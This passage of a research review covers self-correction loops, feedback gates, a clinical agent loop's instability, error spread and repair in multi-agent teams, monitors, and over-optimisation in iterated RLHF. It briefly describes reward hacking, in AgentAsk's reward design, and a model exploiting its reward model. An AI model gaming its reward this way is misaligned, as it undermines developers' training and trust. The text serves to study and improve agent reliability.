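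To find out why, Jiang and colleagues asked models to add or delete a given number of words and counted how many they added or deleted. The ratio of the actual change to the requested change directly measures gain. Qwen3 32B sometimes deleted too many words (a gain above 1) and added too few (a gain below 1). Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the length unchanged for any request between deleting 10 words and adding 20, which is a gain of zero. At zero gain, even perfect feedback would produce no improvement, regardless of the number of rounds.

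Depending on the type of task, 79% to 90% of failed runs repeated an entire earlier draft word for word. Between 49% and 71% of failed runs ended with three identical drafts, and only 8% to 14% ended in a cycle of different drafts.

Deleting the earlier conversation often stopped the repetition. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B were stuck on a draft, they wrote a new one 42 and 49 percentage points more often, respectively, if the history was deleted. Final success rose by only 11 and 5 points, to 22% and 8%. On other tasks and models, the same deletion sometimes made repetition more likely. Fresh starts like those Cursor uses may therefore stop an agent from repeating itself without enabling it to complete the task.

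### When more rounds stop helping

Whether a question is open-ended or multiple-choice also affects how revision fails. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, gave six models, most of them small, the same questions in both forms and let them revise their answers up to five times. Open-ended answers improved in the first one or two rounds, but then the models increasingly drifted, replacing right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers changed much less, so the models usually kept both their right and wrong answers.

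Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a model initially gives the right option too low a probability for its later reasoning to overcome. They counted changed answers but didn't measure those probabilities, so this explanation is untested. Models don't always keep their multiple-choice answers, though. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% when it was asked to review its answers, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the request pushed it towards another option. Where the pattern does hold, an agent choosing among three plans may stick with a bad one, and an agent rewriting a good plan for the fifth time may make it worse.

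Tao and colleagues also found that almost all the benefit of unaided revision came in the first round, even when models had up to five. Seeing another model's answer helped only if that model was stronger, and again only once. The two models in this test, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, made different errors on about 30% of the questions, but repeated exchanges didn't produce lasting gains from that difference.

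Exact feedback can make later rounds of revision worthwhile. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, several models were still improving near the eighth revision on exact-length tasks, where feedback measured the remaining error after each draft. On tasks that required particular words, most of the improvement came early, even though the feedback was equally complete. A limit of one or two rounds is therefore reasonable for unaided revision, but with outside checks the right number depends on the task and the model.

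### Correcting while the answer is still being written

A wrong line early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong, so checking only the finished answer catches the error late. Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check equations as the model writes them. A program sends each completed equation to algebra software, which computes both sides, trying sample values for any unknowns. If the sides differ, the program stops the model, deletes whatever followed the faulty step and adds a short note that the line is wrong, with the two values. The model continues from there. After three rollbacks on one question, the program stops intervening.

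Elimelech and colleagues tested three models on 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B. The models wrote 6% to 7% more text. On average, the rollbacks deleted no more than 16 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, so corrections came very soon after errors. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among answers with a detected error and stayed about the same among the others, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the gain.

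The experiment doesn't show how much the early timing contributed, because the researchers didn't also run the same checker on finished answers and let the model revise them. The method also misses any mistake that isn't a false equation. Depending on the model, the checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of the answers that were wrong without it. In the billing example, it would have passed the planner's assumption about currency, because every sum that followed from the assumption was correct arithmetic. The checker can also reject an equation that is true only under the conditions of the problem, and so interrupt correct work.

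### Correcting less often

When a loop's check is less reliable than algebra, the loop can instead limit how often it revises answers. Zhang tested a gate that decides whether to ask for a revision based on signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with revision every time and 86.0% with the gate. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revision raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but with the gate accuracy stayed at 56.1%. Whether a gate helps therefore has to be tested for each model and task. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate was tested on questions separate from those used to tune it.

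The decision matters more when the loop edits an agent's instructions, since a bad edit affects every later task. In *PID-Gated Continual Prompt Adaptation Under Noisy Feedback* (Xu, 2026), an agent works through 120 steps of a task whose hidden rule or number changes over time. In the main test, 10% of the feedback is false. Xu compares three gates, which take their names from a standard type of industrial controller:

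- The proportional gate calls an editor, itself a language model, after every reported error.
- The integral gate keeps a running total, *A*(*t*) = 0.9*A*(*t* − 1) + *e*(*t*), where *e* is the reported error. It calls the editor when *A* reaches 1.5 and then resets *A* to zero.
- The derivative gate uses the same total but keeps a copy of the old instructions. After an edit it waits five steps, and it restores the copy if the average error has risen by at least 0.15.

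On a task with only right and wrong answers, one error brings the total to 1, which is too low for the integral gate to trigger an edit. A second error within six steps triggers one. This filters out some false reports but not all. If the instructions were perfect and 10% of reports were false, a false report would still have a 47% chance of being followed by another within six steps, triggering an edit.

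Xu's results with the model Qwen3-14B, averaged over five runs, include TextGrad, a published method for improving instructions:

| When the editor runs | Accuracy on a colour rule that reverses | Error on a number that jumps | Error on a number that moves smoothly | Editor calls for the smoothly moving number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 47.8% | 17.6 | 19.4 | 0 |
| Every 15 steps | 68.5% | 12.2 | 19.7 | 8 |
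| Proportional gate | 90.2% | 4.7 | 7.1 | 110 |
| Integral gate | 89.7% | 4.4 | 6.8 | 53 |
| Derivative gate | 83.3% | 10.7 | 9.8 | 20 |
| TextGrad | 88.0% | 5.2 | 8.3 | 165 |

The integral gate performed about as well as the proportional gate with roughly half the calls, so waiting for more evidence saved money. The differences in accuracy and error between the two gates are within the variation between runs, so it isn't clear that waiting also prevented mistakes.

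The derivative gate protected best against bad edits but had the worst results of the three gates. A likely reason is that it pauses for five steps to judge each edit. On the task with a smoothly moving number, it made exactly 20 calls in every run, one every six steps, which is the most the pause allows, and the number kept changing while it waited. These are toy tasks, and the gates control only when an edit happens. Xu leaves the size of each edit, which is closer to gain, to future work.

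### A clinical loop that stopped finding patients

The most detailed record of an unstable revision loop is *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection*, by Cagan, Fard and colleagues (2026) at Massachusetts General Hospital. They used Pythia, a system of five kinds of agent that writes its own instructions for finding a symptom in doctors' notes. One agent labels each note, two explain the errors (one for missed cases and one for false alarms), and two turn these explanations into new instructions. All the agents run on Llama 3.1 70B.

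The researchers had 400 clinician-labelled notes. Pythia used 200 for development, and the researchers used the other 200 for validation, to test whether improvements carried over to new notes. Shortness of breath appeared in 23% of notes, chest pain in 12% and brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, in 3%. For each symptom, Pythia started with only the symptom's name and ran for seven rounds.

In each round, Pythia measured sensitivity (the share of notes with the symptom that it flagged) and specificity (the share of notes without the symptom that it left unflagged). It then tried to improve whichever was below its target, starting with sensitivity if both were. If a new version scored lower than the previous one on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged notes that have the symptom, Pythia went back to the previous version and treated the failed one as an example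 to avoid.

The safeguard didn't prevent instability. For brain fog, sensitivity on the validation notes swung between 1.0 and 0.0. Pythia tightened its instructions to reduce false alarms, missed real cases, loosened them again and overshot. In rounds 3 and 6 it found no cases at all, yet its accuracy was 95% to 97%, because a system that never flags anyone is right about the 97% of notes without brain fog. By the last round, F1 had fallen for all three symptoms:

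| Symptom | F1 in round 1 | F1 in round 7 | F1 with the guide | F1 of the best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.44 (round 2) |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 (round 1) |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.76 (round 6) |

Cagan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that watched each round and, when the score failed to improve, told the system to abandon its approach and try another. For brain fog, this produced the highest F1 on the development notes (0.47) but an F1 of zero on the validation notes, because the guide had led the system to overfit the development notes. The second was a selector agent that let all seven rounds finish and then picked the version with the best development score. It chose round 1 for every symptom and so avoided the collapse.

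The evidence against the guide is strong only for brain fog. For shortness of breath, the guide matched the selector, and for chest pain it scored lower than the selector but higher than the unguided seventh round. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), an article by the same research group, says the guide intensified the swings, but the paper reports that the guide reduced them on the development notes and failed to improve results on new ones. The paper's scores for the guide support overfitting as the explanation, and the paper gives no measurements of larger swings.

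### Delay, gain or a poor measure

Delay is an unlikely cause of the swings, although they look like those of a loop that corrects on old readings. Pythia tested its current instructions in every round before changing them, so its readings were up to date. Without delay, only a gain above 1 causes overshoot.

Too much gain fits the pattern better. Three per cent of 200 notes is six, so the drop in sensitivity means the system went from finding all six cases to finding none. Chance alone is a poor explanation, because a system that found all six would probably have a true detection rate above 54%, and one that found none would probably have a rate below 46%. The new instructions must have changed the system's behaviour a great deal. Pythia didn't limit the size of an edit, and each edit addressed only one kind of error. However, nobody measured the gain or repeated the experiment with smaller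 edits.

The measure was also poor, because about six cases of brain fog had to both guide and judge every revision. An F1 of 0.25 on six cases can mean that the system found one case with one false alarm, or all six with 36 false alarms. With so little evidence, a rule that fits the development notes by luck looks like progress, which would explain the guide's scores of 0.47 and zero. The 95% accuracy could mislead a person reading the results but not the agents, because Pythia guided revisions by sensitivity, specificity and F1.

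The rarity of some symptoms can't fully explain the instability. Cagan and colleagues state that it was worse for rarer symptoms, which is true of the swings in sensitivity. But F1 fell by 45% for shortness of breath and 17% for chest pain, even though about twice as many notes mentioned shortness of breath. The most likely explanation is a combination of large edits and a measure too weak to distinguish good edits from bad ones.

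An experiment could separate the two causes by giving the loop more positive cases while leaving the edits as they are. The hospital's researchers have already tuned an earlier five-agent system on a development set with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, then tested it on data with a realistic share of positive cases, according to HealthDay's *AI Model Can Screen for Cognitive Impairment From Clinical Notes* (2026). The measure would be the main cause if the swings in brain fog disappeared with a balanced set, and the edits would be if the swings continued.

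### Choosing a past version instead of steering

Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing among finished versions may be safer than intervening during revision. They reason that a guide gives the system more ways to overfit, while the selector chooses among versions produced without using its selection criterion. The second part is doubtful because Pythia's safeguard already compared versions by that criterion, development F1. Pythia's standard procedure also ends by choosing the version with the best development score, so the selector seems to add little.

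Since the selector always chose round 1, the hospital could have stopped there with the same results and avoided the computation for the other six rounds. Selection limited the damage from a bad measure but couldn't make up for it, because the selector relied on the same few cases and missed the better brain fog instructions from round 2.

Going back to a past version of the instructions is safe only if the task stays the same. The symptoms in a fixed set of notes don't change, but the rule in Xu's tasks does, so instructions that were best 30 steps ago may now be wrong. Choosing a version afterwards is also safe only if the bad versions did no harm while they ran. Pythia's failed rounds affected only a test set, but a team of agents that revises its instructions while serving patients or customers can't undo what a bad version has already done.

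*Improving the Improver* (2026) combines steering with selection in a clinical agent that edits itself. The system examines current errors, evidence from past edits and likely risks, then tests each edit in stages. A separate judge decides whether to adopt it. The system also keeps evidence from rejected edits to inform later proposals. The paper identifies overfitting to the development set as a risk of methods that rely on total scores. A separate judge reduces that risk most if it scores edits on cases the editing agents have never seen. For a symptom as rare as brain fog, a hospital would have to label about 33 new notes to find each case.

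## Experiments on error spread and repair in teams of agents

In a team, one agent's wrong answer can mislead the others. Researchers study this by observing the mistakes that different kinds of teams make on their own, or by planting a known mistake and tracking it from agent to agent.

### Five designs and three measures of error

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing, software repair and crafting items in Minecraft. They tested up to nine models on each set, for a total of 260 configurations, and matched the prompts, tools and computing budgets. In an independent team, agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralized team has an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and checks the results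 before combining them. Agents in a decentralized team debate until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, and its workers also send some messages directly to each other.

The failure ratios below follow from the average success rates, and the other columns are the paper's results.

| Design | Error amplification in run records | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Turns per task |
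|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 | 11.4 |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 | 26.1 |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 | 44.3 |

Kim and colleagues define the amplification factor, 17.2 for independent teams, as the extra work that coordination failures cause, and they estimate it from the tokens in the run records. It does not mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often, since a single agent already fails on 53% of tasks and that rate can't even double. The main text gives no formula for the estimate. It also reports no coordination failures in independent teams, because their agents don't coordinate, so it is hard to see what grew 17-fold.

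The paper's third measure is the rate of factual errors, as judged by validators for each kind of task. Independent teams made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent, and the three designs in which agents check each other's work made 22.7% fewer on average. Both are relative changes, so an error rate of 20% would rise to 20.9% or fall to 15.5%. A centralized team can therefore have an amplification factor of 4.4 and still make fewer factual errors than one agent.

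The factual error rates are better evidence that checking helps than the contrast between 17.2 and 4.4. But although agents made fewer factual errors, they solved about the same number of tasks on average. Results varied widely between tasks. A coordinator raised scores by 80.8% on financial analysis, where agents could research different aspects in parallel, and lowered them by 50.3% in Minecraft, where each step depended on the last.

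More links between agents also brought new errors. Coordination failures occurred at a rate of 1.8% in teams linked only through an orchestrator, and 12.4% in hybrid teams, where workers also message each other. Hybrid teams also made more numerical errors than a single agent because workers passed rounding errors to each other.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a regression to predict the success of each configuration. It explained about 37% of the variation in success among configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so all the measures of coordination together added very little. Amplification by itself had no significant effect, but it takes only five values, one per design, so the regression can hardly separate its effect from those of other differences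 between the designs. The regression identified the best design in 87% of held-out cases, which makes it more useful for choosing a team than for explaining how errors spread.

The independent team is also a weak baseline because it doesn't vote on its answers. Huang and colleagues found that a majority vote among nine separate answers beat debate, which suggests that separate agents can do well when something compares their answers.

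### Following a planted error

Errors that arise naturally are hard to trace because nobody knows where they began. If researchers plant an error, they know its content and starting point.

Xie and colleagues tested teams of agents in six software frameworks, giving the first agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five frameworks, every agent came to rely on the notice, even though some of these teams included reviewers. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89% of agents did. These figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was part of the first agent's basic instructions, which an agent is meant to follow.

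In star-shaped teams, an error planted with the coordinator reached all the agents in both CrewAI and LangGraph. An error planted with a worker reached 15.9% of agents in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. A coordinator thus stops most of its workers' errors but spreads its own, so its work most needs an outside check.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they corrected an error at step 2, it had affected 1.0 rounds of work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. This measure counts the faulty work produced before the correction, so it should rise with any delay. It doesn't show whether late corrections fail more often.

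*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025) describes a similar test of six systems on four kinds of task, in which agents made deliberate mistakes. Performance fell by 5.5% in a hierarchy where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. The researchers then let agents challenge each other's outputs and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. These measures recovered up to 96.4% of the errors.

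### Predicting spread from each agent's response

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure how each agent responds to a changed input and use the results to calculate what the whole team will do. Their method, REPA, avoids testing every possible error in every possible place, which would be slow.

They run each question twice under the same conditions, with and without a planted error. Another language model, the observer, compares the two runs and scores how much each agent's input and output changed, from 0 to 1. It gives separate scores for factual errors, invented content, faithfulness to sources and irrelevance. From these scores, Yu and colleagues estimate how changes in incoming messages combine into a change in the agent's input, and how that change affects its output. With only one kind of error, the model would be

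change in input = weighted sum of the changes in incoming messages

change in output = *m* × change in input

where *m* is the agent's response. An agent with an *m* below 1 weakens an error and one with an *m* above 1 strengthens it. REPA uses tables of numbers in place of *m* and the weights, because a factual error in the input can also lead to, say, invented content in the output.

Suppose a planted error changes a planner's input by 0.8. If the planner's *m* is 0.5, its output changes by 0.4. Two workers read this output in full. One has an *m* of 0.5, so its output changes by 0.2, and the other has an *m* of 1.2, so its output changes by 0.48. A writer gives each worker's message a weight of 0.5, so its input changes by 0.1 + 0.24 = 0.34. If the writer's *m* is 1, the final product also changes by 0.34. Given each agent's *m*, the calculation needs only the size of the first change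 and the pattern of messages, because each agent's predicted output becomes part of the next agent's input.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models in six team layouts, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the planted error affected the final output and compared this ranking with the one REPA predicted. The average rank correlation, where 1 means identical order, was 0.84. It was 0.47 for a regression that related the planted error directly to the final output and ignored the agents in between.

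That regression is a weak baseline because it pooled errors planted with one agent and errors given to all of them. REPA accounts for placement, and placement made a large difference, so part of its advantage may come from this extra information. The scoring is also a problem because the observer's prompt for these results included information about the planted error, with an instruction not to treat it as evidence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring was not fully blind and that their later check of the observer does not validate it.

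REPA is also much better at ranking conditions than at predicting the size of an effect. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for the direct regression. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation averaged 0.81, but the average error ranged from 0.02 to 0.49. A team could use REPA to decide which agents to protect first, but not to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

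Yu and colleagues used the estimated responses to choose one agent in each team, then gave that agent passages relevant to the question, which a search program found. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than without the passages, and the teams used 16% more tokens. Giving the passages to every agent used far more tokens. Compared with that, giving them to one agent was 2 points less accurate with one model, 4 points more accurate with another and clearly worse with the third.

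The 19-point gain shows how much evidence helped with ordinary questions. This test had no planted errors, so the gain doesn't measure how well REPA repairs them. The test also didn't compare REPA's choice with giving the passages to a randomly chosen agent. But delivering them where REPA chose worked better than giving them to the agents at the start of the workflow, and used fewer tokens, so where the passages are delivered seems to matter.

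### Messages that arrive late, damaged or not at all

An agent can do its own work correctly and still mislead the team if its message arrives incomplete. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, planted such faults in 100 tasks, including web shopping, website administration and software repair. They altered the request to a worker, the result that a tool sent back, or the evidence the worker passed to the agents that check it and decide. Of the 15,882 runs in which a fault took effect, 80.2% failed, though some of those would have failed without the fault.

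About a fifth of the failures with complete records (20.7%) were silent, meaning that the team continued without any immediate sign of trouble. The share depended on the fault:

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Content changed | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

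Software can detect a missing message, but an incomplete one looks normal, so the next agent reads it and carries on. The scoring also adds to the number of silent failures. In one run, three required fields of evidence disappeared and the final answer was still right, but the run counted as a failure because the evidence did not support the answer. An auditor would consider this a failure, but a customer might not notice it.

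Teams recovered from a fault when they had another way to get the same information. On the administration tasks, for example, an agent that lost a tool's result could sometimes look up the table again. In 82 of 110 such runs with one model, the agent received a later table, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. When the evidence handover failed, no agent looked anything up again, because the searching had already ended.

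A second route for the evidence helped much more. Zhou and colleagues compared a chain, a hierarchy in which a supervisor delegates to a worker, and a "flat" layout, which adds to the chain a direct link from the worker to the agent that makes the final decision. Across all faults, the flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the chain and 3.2% for the hierarchy. Nearly all of this advantage came from faults at the evidence handover, which affected only one of the two routes. When the fault came earlier, both routes carried the same damaged information and the advantage was below one percentage point.

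The extra route hardly reduced silent failures, which people are least likely to notice. These fell from 17.6% of runs in the chain to 16.6% in the flat layout, where they made up over half of the remaining failures.

The hierarchy that did poorly in Zhou and colleagues' test differs from the one that did best in the earlier test of faulty agents. There, two subordinate agents could compare their work, whereas Zhou and colleagues' supervisor depended on a single message from one worker. The word "hierarchical" is therefore a poor guide to how well a team tolerates faults.

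Better models made little difference. Switching to another of the three models turned 0.2% to 4.5% of failures into successes, compared with 19.3% to 27.0% for switching to the flat layout. A model cannot use evidence it never receives, although a better one might notice that a message is incomplete. Yu and colleagues found a similar limit. Their largest model was the most accurate in every layout, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 percentage points of accuracy when all agents received the same false information. Neither study used a leading model, so it is unclear whether the strongest models would notice more of these faults.

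*MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to a wider range of problems, with 15 types of fault in three kinds of team. Drawing on records of failed runs, Meiklejohn (2026) argues in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* that failures between agents need structural solutions, because better prompts don't give an agent a sense of what other agents need to know. The large effect of layout in Zhou and colleagues' experiment supports this view.

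### Blocking claims by their lineage

Xie and colleagues' filter, which slowed the spread of false claims in the earlier models, sits between the agents and handles each message as follows:

1. It splits the message into separate claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. The record also shows where each claim came from and which others support or contradict it.
2. It passes claims that follow from confirmed ones, blocks claims that contradict them, and marks the rest as uncertain.
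3. Its setting determines what happens to uncertain claims. The fast setting forwards them with a warning, the balanced setting checks only those from influential agents such as a coordinator, and the strict setting checks them all against a knowledge base with the help of a language model.
4. If it has blocked a claim, it returns the message to the sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. After a limited number of attempts, it drops claims that are still false and forwards uncertain ones with a warning.

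Xie and colleagues planted one false claim per run and compared the filter with three other methods. In self-checking, each agent reviewed its own message before sending it. A message guard replaced any message it flagged as unsafe with a placeholder, and a routing guard checked whether each handover between agents followed the rules. The last column below is estimated by assuming that unsuccessful runs use as many tokens as successful ones.

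| Method | False claim kept out of the final product | Product usable and free of the claim | Tokens per successful run | Tokens per usable product, counting unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 40,000 |
| Filter, fast | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 24,000 |
| Filter, balanced | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 34,000 |
| Filter, strict | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 62,000 |
| Message guard | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 181,000 |
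| Routing guard | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 83,000 |

The guards stopped most false claims, but often by stopping the work too, so their overhead is larger once the ruined runs are counted. When a guard replaces a message with a placeholder, the next agent lacks information it needs, much as when messages were lost in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The fast filter has the best balance of token use and usable products in this test. The strict setting uses nearly three times as many tokens and yields five more usable products per hundred runs.

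The paper reports that the filter prevented final spread in at least 89% of runs, averaged over three frameworks and three wordings of the false claim. In the worst single case, the fast setting in LangGraph, it did so in 58% of runs.

Blocking was essential. With blocking and rewriting switched off, detection alone kept the claim out in only 3.1% of runs, compared with 2.2% without any filter, and used almost five times as many tokens.

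False alarms are harder to assess. The first comparison uses a small language model, which wrongly passed 2.3% of unsupported claims in a separate test, compared with 20.5% for the larger GPT-4o-mini. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 52 claims, eight of them supported, and with the small model recognising four of those eight. If these counts are right, the filter treats about half of all supported claims as uncertain, which is a major drawback of the strict setting.

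Because every run contained a planted claim, the results also don't measure how often the filter spoils a run that would have gone well. Suppose false claims ruin 5% of a team's runs and the filter rescues 88% of those. To reduce the total number of ruined runs, the filter must spoil fewer than 4.6% of the other runs.

The filter also depends on its record being right. In the billing example, the planner's statement about whole currency units might enter the record as confirmed before anyone runs the program. The filter would then block the worker's correct report that the provider uses cents. Checking the first claims against external evidence reduces this risk, but Xie and colleagues built the knowledge base for their tests themselves, and a team doing new work may not have one.

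### Asking before passing work on

Many handovers fail because a message is unclear or incomplete, and asking a question may be enough to fix that. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators classify errors in 824 records of agents' messages. In 36.8% of cases an agent passed on a wrong or malformed result, and in 29.1% it left out necessary information. In 27.3% the agents used a name or reference differently, and in 6.8% the work went to an agent that lacked the required skill.

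Their system, AgentAsk, reads each message at the handover and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to say. It first learns from examples written by a stronger model. It then trains by trial and error, with these rewards:

- It gains a point if its question leaves nothing to clarify, and loses a point if the handover needs another question.
- It loses points for asking too often.
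- It gains points for a well-formed question and for a correct final answer.

As AgentAsk is trained, the reward for the whole team's success is given more weight. Without this reward, AgentAsk could score well by asking easy questions that are quickly resolved and change nothing, a form of reward hacking.

AgentAsk raised accuracy by at most 4.69% across five sets of tasks and added less than 10% to time and cost. The gain is smaller than those in the tests with planted errors, but AgentAsk had to correct mistakes that agents make on their own, and many of their runs need no repair.

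A question helps most when some agent already has the answer. That is more likely with omissions and confused references, which together make up 56% of the annotated errors, than with wrong results. If AgentAsk had asked the planner in the billing example which unit the provider uses, the planner would have confidently repeated its mistake. Finding the right unit would have required checking the provider's records.

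### Finding the faulty agent and choosing a repair

Run-time monitors track a team of agents while it works. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that can plant faults in messages, model calls and tool calls, and that produces matching records of the normal and faulty runs. The tool doesn't yet compare the runs or rank possible causes, so users have to find the cause themselves.

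A monitor can detect only faults that affect what it measures. *LumiMAS* (2025) tested a real-time monitor on seven applications. One planted fault made an agent produce output in the wrong format, which led to extra tokens and longer running times. Another added false information to the user's request. Token counts and running times can reveal the formatting fault, but an agent can work with false information at its normal speed, so a monitor also has to examine the content.

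A monitor also has to distinguish the agent that caused a problem from those that were affected by it. To test this, Yu and colleagues disabled one agent so that it returned only a placeholder, and measured how much each agent's work declined compared with a healthy run. They subtracted the part of each decline that upstream agents could explain and picked the agent with the largest remainder. This method identified the disabled agent 77% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%. Picking the agent whose work had changed most identified the disabled agent 43% of the time, with a false positive rate of 23%.

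In a related test, restoring the original instructions of the agent that REPA had picked raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the 32% that healthy teams achieved. This is an easy case because a placeholder is more obvious than a plausible mistake. The method also needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which a company may not have when something goes wrong in live use.

A team that has located a fault still has to choose a suitable repair. Zhou and colleagues tested one repair that resends lost messages and ignores duplicates, and another that checks whether a message contains the required evidence and, if not, fetches it again from its source. Of 106 failed runs, resending rescued 72 and the evidence check rescued the other 34, with no overlap. Resending an incomplete message doesn't supply the missing evidence, and an evidence check can't restart work that never reached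 the worker.

Using both repairs brought the success rate to 100% under all five faults in this test. In a separate test on Reddit tasks, the evidence check raised the success rate with incomplete messages from 44% to 78%, matching the rate without any fault. The check triggered no unnecessary fetches in fault-free runs, and it used 13% to 15% fewer web requests than fetching the evidence every time.

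These results are close to the best one could hope for, because Zhou and colleagues knew which faults they would plant and chose repairs to match. Their system also runs both repairs side by side, so it never has to diagnose the fault. They leave to future work an orchestrator that would choose among resending, rerouting, checking and fetching again. It could make a new kind of error by choosing the wrong repair, and its value would depend on how often it did.

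### Errors that nobody planted

Experiments that plant errors in a team of agents can show what happens after a mistake enters the team, but not how often mistakes occur. A repair method that corrects nine out of ten planted failures may be of little use to a team that rarely has such failures, especially if the method slows every message.

Planted errors may also differ in content from natural ones. Researchers usually plant a claim that the task's evidence contradicts, so a careful agent can reject it. A natural mistake often seems plausible to the model that makes it, so agents with the same blind spots are less likely to reject it. In that case, tests with planted errors make teams look better at recovering than they are. When the planted claim arrives as an instruction, as in Xie and colleagues' six frameworks, the tests may instead make them look worse.

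Errors that all agents share are probably the most serious gap. In the closest test, Yu and colleagues gave false information either to one agent or to every agent that received the question. Accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points when one agent received it and by 16 to 27 when they all did. In the first case, the other agents still had the right information and could outweigh the error. Zhou and colleagues found the same limit in their repairs. When a fault hit every route the evidence could take, none of the 18 protected runs succeeded in either layout they tested.

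Both tests concern shared information, which a team can in principle replace by going to a better source. A shared blind spot in the model is worse, because the agents may misread the better source too. Researchers can't create such a blind spot by planting a false statement in a prompt. They could instead collect real mistakes from logs like those that Lin and colleagues annotated and insert them into new runs at a known point. They could then compare checkers that run on the same model with checkers that run on a different model or use an outside test.

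## Experiments on how feedback changes agents' goals and conduct

Most of the corrections described so far changed an answer, a message or a set of instructions. Feedback can also change how an agent acts on every later task if developers train the model on it or the agent stores it in memory, and any errors in the feedback then persist too.

### Repeated training on human preferences

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to write answers that the reward model scores highly. As with the Elo ratings in the oversight games, the difference between two answers' scores gives the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. On the reward model's scale, a 2-point difference means an 88% chance.

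The reward model learns from answers that the language model wrote before this training. As the language model changes, it writes answers unlike any in that data, and some of them get high scores that people wouldn't give. Over-optimisation occurs when training keeps raising the score while the answers get worse. It resembles the trouble with delay, since the reward model relies on old readings of the agent. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model:

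total reward = reward model's score − *β* × ln(*π*/*π*₀)

Here *π* and *π*₀ are the probabilities that the current and original models give to the answer, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can repeat the process by collecting comparisons of the latest model's answers, fitting a new reward model and training again.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well repeated rounds of feedback and training work. They replaced human judges with a reward model of 7 billion parameters and treated its preferences as the true ones. In each round, this model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers fitted a smaller reward model (70 million parameters) to these comparisons and used it to train a language model with 410 million parameters. They ran almost every design eight times, with four rounds in each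 run. Because the large reward model can score any answer, they could see when the small reward model's scores diverged from the true preferences.

In the first round, the true score collapsed to below zero once the language model had moved far from its starting point. With the best designs, it stayed positive in later rounds. The gap between the two reward models shrank each round, but most designs gained little after the third, and a small gap remained after the fourth.

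Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. By the fourth round, it had four times as many comparisons as in the first. But a reward model fitted only to the newest comparisons also did much better than the first round's model, so up-to-date comparisons help even when their number stays the same.

### Why a fresh start worked best

Wolf and colleagues compared starting each round of training from the latest model, from a blend of earlier ones, and from the base model, which had learned to follow instructions but had no preference training. Restarting from the base model was the most robust approach.

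Models that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in the second round, and their average true score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Restarted models with the same way of choosing data kept improving, which shows that the feedback got better each round, but the continued models could no longer benefit from it. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the models' answers. Training can only reinforce answers that a model still sometimes gives, and long optimisation had narrowed the range. Blended models improved steadily on average, but the runs that had over-optimised most did not recover.

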